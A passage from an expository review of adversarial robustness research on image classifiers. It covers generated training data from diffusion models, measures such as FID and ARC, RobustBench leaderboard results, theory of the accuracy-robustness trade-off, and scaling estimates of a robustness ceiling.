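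| 1 million | 91.13% / 90.89% | 63.35% / 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% / 91.15% | 64.53% / 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by 9 points. With 500,000 generated images it disappeared, and the best point in training had 90.76% clean and 62.76% robust accuracy. Beyond a million, adding more images helped little by itself, but it made longer training useful. With 20 million images, training for six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31% and clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58%. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

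The result with 500,000 EDM images is close to the 89.42% and 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues got with 500,000 images from Tiny Images, although they trained for longer. Good generated images therefore seem to help about as much as the same number of real images with pseudo-labels. The main advantage of generated images is their unlimited supply.

With a million generated images and the same length of training, WRN-28-10 had 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy using DDPM images and CutMix, and 91.43% and 63.96% using EDM images. Part of this difference comes from class-conditional generation, in which the user specifies the class of each image, so a classifier isn't needed to label it afterward. In a direct comparison, class-conditional EDM images gave 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, while unconditional ones with pseudo-labels gave 89.76% and 62.45%. Label smoothing, which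 trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the given label, added another 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 of robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also filtered the images. To make the set of one million, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that a standard classifier scored highest. They did not test a million unfiltered images, so the effect of filtering alone is unknown. Keeping all five million gave the same clean accuracy and 0.7 points more robust accuracy, so filtering is at best useful for choosing a small set.

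The method helped even more on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. WRN-70-16 reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. The best earlier model without external data, which used DDPM images, had 63.56% and 34.64%, and the best with external data had 69.15% and 36.88%. Clean accuracy rose by 11.7 points over the DDPM model, compared with 4.5 points on CIFAR-10. The larger gain would make sense if a shortage of images per class had been holding robust models back.

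### When FID predicts robustness

Wang and colleagues concluded that a lower FID leads to higher clean and robust accuracy, which seems to conflict with the comparison of StyleGAN2 and DDPM. They compared images sampled in different ways from the same diffusion model. With 5 denoising steps, class-conditional EDM had an FID of 35.54 and gave 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.82 and robust accuracy was 63.35%. In another test, they kept an older diffusion network and improved only its sampling procedure, and FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98 while robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%.

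In these experiments only the quality of the generator's output changes, not its training, so FID is a fair guide to robustness. It is much less reliable for comparing different generators. The 5-step EDM images have a far worse FID than BigGAN's 13.78, yet the classifier trained on them was 1.8 points more robust than the one trained on BigGAN images. Even among EDM images, the unconditional ones had a better FID than the class-conditional ones (1.96 against 2.48) but gave slightly less robustness, perhaps because their labels are less reliable.

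In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) looked for a measure that would work across generators. They first proved that a classifier's average robustness (the mean distance from an image to the nearest one it gets wrong) can differ between real and generated images by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance the generated images of each class would have to move to match the distribution of real images in that class.

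That distance is hard to compute from samples, so they trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. Without an attacker, even a small network succeeds almost perfectly for every generator, which reveals nothing about which generator is better. As the attacker's limit ε grows, the success rate falls toward 50%, and it falls sooner when the two distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and the 50% line:

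ARC = ∫ ( accuracy at ε − ½ ) dε

ARC correctly ranked the generators by how much robustness their images gave to classifiers of real photographs, but FID did not. Diffusion models again did better than GANs. The case for ARC rests on these experiments, because the theory supports it only loosely. The Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC but may be much larger, so a small ARC does not guarantee a small distance.

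### Why CutMix stopped helping

Wang and colleagues tested CutMix and four other augmentations with a million EDM-generated images, and none improved robust accuracy over ordinary cropping and flipping. CutMix lowered it from 63.35% to 62.81%. They thought this contradicted earlier work and suspected that differences in implementation were the reason.

The earlier results are less contradictory than they appear. When Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to DDPM images on WRN-28-10, the architecture Wang and colleagues used for this test, robust accuracy stayed at 60.73%. With images from Tiny Images, it fell by one point. CutMix improved robust accuracy with added data only on WRN-70-16, by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Its large gain without added data came from preventing robust overfitting, which enough extra images already do. The results do differ on clean accuracy, which CutMix raised by 1.4 points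 with DDPM images but not with EDM images. Clean accuracy without CutMix was already about 5 points higher with EDM images, so CutMix may have had less room to improve it.

### Later uses of diffusion models

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that by late 2025 all the top models on RobustBench for adversarial robustness used generated data. Some newer work kept the images and changed the classifier. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained vision transformers on the 50 million EDM images. Vision transformers split an image into patches, learn which patches to relate to one another, and usually need a lot of data. The largest model, trained five times as long as Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10,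 and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100.

Generated images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of a smaller transformer. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on generated images alone gave almost the same results, 94.41% and 73.56%.

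Other researchers have used the diffusion model's internal features, the numbers it computes while removing noise. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on these features without full adversarial training. This takes little compute, but the classifiers are less robust than the best adversarially trained models. The method also adds random noise to each image it classifies. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found that an attack accounting for this randomness cut one reported robust accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%.

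Huang and colleagues instead used the diffusion model's features during adversarial training, where they trained the classifier to make its own features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the unattacked version. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training. When the training data also included 20 million generated images, this method raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. Clean accuracy improved much more without generated images, rising from 84.62% to 89.18% for a WRN-34-10, while robust accuracy rose from 55.27% to 57.71%. A diffusion model can evidently pass on much of what it has learned from the training set without generating new images.

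Their experiments also revise the modest ImageNet result of 2021. Adding four million images from a newer diffusion model raised the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, from 71.91% to 74.40% and its robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%. Adding the feature signal raised them further, to 76.30% and 56.42%. These networks started from strong pretrained weights, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-152, but they show that generated images can help on large photographs too.

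Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works. They found that classifiers trained with it rely on fewer independent directions in their feature space, possibly because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. This would help explain why FID is a poor way to rank generators. However, better sampling from the same diffusion model did improve robustness, so quality must matter to some extent.

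## What the leaderboard record says about the trade-off

RobustBench lets readers follow both measures of the trade-off from year to year. The model that led its CIFAR-10 board in April 2026 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It is a 94-layer Wide ResNet trained on 300 million generated images. The table compares it with leading models of earlier years. The penalty is the model's clean accuracy subtracted from 96.0%, Bunzel's reference for a standard WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure on record for each model.

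| Year | Model | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Penalty (points) | Clean-to-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 6.3 | 30.2 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | none | 85.29% | 57.14% | 10.7 | 28.2 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 4.9 | 25.2 |
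| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | generated | 88.74% | 66.10% | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 3.8 | 25.7 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.3 | 20.0 |

Without external data, the penalty fell by about four-fifths, from 11.1 points to 2.3. The gap between clean and robust accuracy fell by only about a third, and it didn't change between 2021 and 2023 because both accuracies rose by about 4.5 points. The gap therefore doesn't reflect most of the progress on ordinary images.

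### Comparing the entries fairly

The models differ in size and training time as well as in data. The 2020 model without added images trained for 200 epochs of 50,000 images each (the size of CIFAR-10's training set), and the 2021 model, with the same architecture, trained for 2,000. Longer training alone can't explain the gain in clean accuracy, because it made robust models worse when no generated images were used. The step from 2021 to 2023 is closer to a controlled comparison. Both models are WRN-70-16s trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. The main change was the diffusion model that supplied the images, and the penalty fell from 7.3 points to 2.8.

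The choice of reference model matters more as the penalty gets smaller. The 2024 leader's penalty is 1.1 points against RobustBench's standard model, which has 94.78% accuracy, but 5.8 points against the best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which has 99.5%. A fair reference would also be trained on the same extra data. Extra data raised the clean accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' standard model by 0.4 points. If 50 million generated images helped a standard model as much, the 2023 penalty would be about 3.2 points.

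The board ranks models by robust accuracy, so it favors models that give up some clean accuracy for robustness. A WRN-28-10 from 2023 has 93.69% clean accuracy, as high as the leader's, but ranks eighteenth because its robust accuracy is 63.89%. Two other entries blend the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate ResNet-152. One reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the other reaches 95.23% and 68.06%. Their clean accuracy is less than a point below the 96.0% reference, but they should be compared with the ResNet-152, which probably exceeds 96.0% on its own.

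High clean accuracy is evidence of a better trade-off only if the model is actually robust. One model on the leaderboard has 93.79% clean accuracy but 0.26% robust accuracy. Another, from 2021, had 93.73% clean accuracy and appeared to have 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but perturbations made against a different model reduced its robust accuracy to 64.20%. An add-on to the 2024 leader raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced it to 73.10%, below that of the original model.

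Wu and colleagues' vision transformer was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. Its 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy would both have been the highest among single networks. Its clean accuracy is 0.2 points below the 96.0% reference, but that figure comes from a much older kind of network.

### Other benchmarks

The RobustBench table has no standard model for CIFAR-100, so the penalty itself can't be calculated. The change in penalty between two models of the same architecture still can, because both would be compared with the same standard accuracy. The clean accuracy of a WRN-70-16 rose from 60.86% without added images to 75.22% with generated ones, so its penalty fell by 14.4 points. The gap between its clean and robust accuracy grew slightly, from 30.8 points to 32.6.

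Under the ℓ2 limit of 128/255, the clean-accuracy penalty on CIFAR-10 almost disappears with generated images. Without added images, the best WRN-70-16 of 2020 had 90.90% clean accuracy. With generated images, Wang and colleagues reached 95.54%, within half a point of the 96.0% reference. Their model's robust accuracy was 84.86%. On SVHN at 8/255, generated images raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy from 92.87% to 95.56% and its robust accuracy from 56.83% to 64.01%.

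ImageNet is a poor test of whether the accuracy penalty for robustness changed, because the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software doesn't separate such a change from the effects of better architectures and pretraining. The leader, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 76.52% of the standard model, which is a ResNet-50. The best robust ResNet-50 in the table, from 2020, has 64.02% clean accuracy, a penalty of 12.5 points.

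### How much of the cost could be inherent

A conflict in the distribution of images, like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, would limit every classifier, however much data it had. Any existing model therefore puts an upper bound on the conflict. The 2024 leader has 93.68% clean accuracy, so even if a perfect standard classifier exists, the inherent cost of 73.71% robust accuracy is at most 6.3 points. TRADES had less robustness and almost 9 points less clean accuracy, and none of that difference can have been inherent. (This argument says nothing about higher levels of robustness. A classifier with 95% robust accuracy might have to give up much more.)

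One possible cause of the avoidable part is a shortage of training examples. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) built an artificial task in which such a shortage is enough to produce the trade-off. Each input is a single number, almost always a whole number, and an attacker can shift it up or down by a fixed amount smaller than one half. The correct output is the nearest whole number, but the training outputs contain some noise. The true function is a staircase, flat around every whole number, so it is both accurate and robust.

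With few examples, standard training fits a straight line that is nearly right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set. Adversarial training also has to make the function flat around each training example, so it builds steps where it has data but has little information about the function between them. In the simulations, the robust model did worse than the standard one with 40 examples. With 25,000, the training set contained every whole number and the robust model did better, because it also got the rare shifted inputs right. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution and the whole effect is statistical. When the true function was changed to a flat line, robustness no longer required a complicated function, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

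The researchers then looked for the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked, so they were large enough to fit the data. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the penalty shrank as the number of training images grew. The researchers extrapolated that it would vanish with enough data, and it has since shrunk considerably on the leaderboard.

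Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend, in which adversarial training helped on small training sets but hurt on larger ones. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialization, with which adversarial training never did worse than standard training. Theory also allows both trends. In their next paper, Raghunathan and colleagues describe a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that under a weak attacker, the penalty can first grow with the number of examples and then shrink to zero. Under an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the penalty persists even with unlimited data.

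### Why self-training removes the cost in linear regression

That next paper, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explains how even correctly labeled extra examples can do harm. The setting is linear regression without noise. Each output is y = xᵀθ*, and there are more features than training examples, so many values of θ fit the data perfectly. The learner takes the one with the smallest norm. Its clean error is

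(θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*)

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs (their second moments, strictly), which gives more weight to directions in which inputs vary a lot.

Suppose that there are three features, the true parameters are (1, 0, 0), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The learner picks the smallest solution that fits, which is (0, 0, 0). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The learner then picks (½, ½, 0). The error in the first parameter falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If Σ weights the first direction by 1 and the second by 10, the clean error rises from 1 to ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75. The extra example was correct, but the learner split its effect between the first two parameters when only the first should have changed. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three parameters.

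Robust self-training, the method of Carmon and colleagues, fixes this by using unlabeled inputs to show which directions matter. In the linear version, the learner chooses θ to minimize

E over unlabeled inputs [ (xᵀθ − xᵀθ_std)² ]

where θ_std is the standard solution. It considers only those θ that fit the labeled examples and give the same output for every allowed perturbation of an input. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the result never has a higher clean error than the standard solution, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

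The proof is geometric. The true θ* meets all the conditions, so it is in the set of candidates. Self-training picks the candidate closest to the standard solution, measuring distance by the same Σ that defines clean error. Because the conditions are linear, moving from the standard solution to the closest point in the set can't increase the distance to any other point in the set, including θ*. Since the chosen function gives the same output for perturbed inputs, an attacker can't add any error.

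The theorem assumes unlimited unlabeled data, no noise and a true function whose output no allowed perturbation changes. The last assumption rules out an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. The theorem therefore shows that limited data alone can cause a trade-off, which unlabeled data can then remove, but it does not establish whether photographs meet the last assumption.

The neural network experiments give a less clear result than the theorem. Self-training with the 500,000 photographs from Tiny Images raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard model trained with the same photographs had 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap between the two was 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 when neither model used the photographs.

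Raghunathan and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts of the image. Training for robustness to these changes slightly raised clean accuracy even without new images, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%. Perhaps the training did not reduce accuracy because ordinary photographs already vary in the same way.

### Whether the classes are far enough apart

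If real classes are well separated, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Suppose any two images of different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one color value. An attacker who changes each color value by at most 8/255 then always leaves an image closer to its original than to any image of another class, so a classifier that finds the nearest real image and uses its class would never be wrong. Yang and colleagues (2020) argued along these lines that functions whose output changes only gradually around each image can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites this position as one side of an open debate. The argument doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from 50,000 examples. A finite set of photographs can also be well separated when the full range of possible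 photographs is not.

Pang and colleagues place part of the conflict in the training objective. Adversarial training asks the network to give a perturbed image x′ the same class probabilities as the original x. But the true probabilities can change a little between x and x′. For example, a blurry animal may be a cat with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.65 in the other. By the usual definition, a model that knew these probabilities exactly would still have some robust error, and training would push it toward a function that is too smooth. They proposed to compare the network's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

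E [ max over x′ of KL( p_true(· | x′) ‖ p(· | x′) ) ]

The true probabilities now minimize the error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict at this level. The test of robustness stays the same because the most likely class is assumed not to change within the limit.

Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so Pang and colleagues derived bounds that hold when a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, and in practice used the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, the change raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and left robust accuracy almost constant (49.14% and 49.44%). On a WRN-28-10 with a million DDPM images, clean accuracy was 88.10% and robust accuracy 61.51%, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues' model without CutMix. Much of the WRN-28-10 gain came from a lower β, since with β = 6 the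 new loss gave only 86.64% and 60.78%. Still, the ResNet-18 result, obtained with no change in the data, suggests that a point or two of the penalty came from the loss function. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

### The trade-off that remains

Tuning can still exchange one accuracy for the other. Wang and colleagues varied β, the weight of stability in TRADES, on a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images:

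| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Increasing β from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Five repeated runs at β = 5 had standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12 points, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain these changes. Beyond 5, clean accuracy keeps falling and robust accuracy no longer rises. Wang and colleagues chose β = 5 because it gave the highest robust accuracy. At β = 2, the penalty in this experiment would have been 3.5 points instead of 4.9.

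We would expect this kind of trade-off in any network trained for two goals with limited capacity and data, so it doesn't establish an inherent conflict between them. Adding generated images did not remove the trade-off, but every setting in the table is far better on both measures than the same network trained without them, which had 84.55% and 54.37%.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from generators of different quality. Then they fitted formulas for the loss on test images, of which the simplest is

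L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on the generator's FID, so the formula can also estimate the result for perfect generated images.

The fits implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. But the fits also predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

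To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated the team's best model. The people averaged 25 points lower accuracy on these than on the clean versions. Assuming they would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

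Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, and many of these images clearly showed an object of that class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

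The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive, but neither is precise. The fits extrapolate far beyond the largest experiment, and three researchers are a very small sample. The attacks targeted the network, so the study did not measure how well people would handle perturbations designed to fool them. The share of invalid images could also depend on the model, since earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on standard ones.

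The invalid images weaken the claim that perturbations within 8/255 never change what a picture shows. Raghunathan and colleagues relied on that claim when they cited people as proof that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Some conflict between robustness and accuracy therefore seems likely in the distribution itself at this limit. This conflict need not lower clean accuracy, because a classifier could label the original photographs correctly and fail only on their invalid versions, which would lower only its robust accuracy. Adversarial training doesn't allow this, because it penalizes the network whenever it assigns a perturbed image to a new class, even if the picture now shows that class. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid images, so some of the remaining accuracy penalty may come from teaching networks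 wrong labels.
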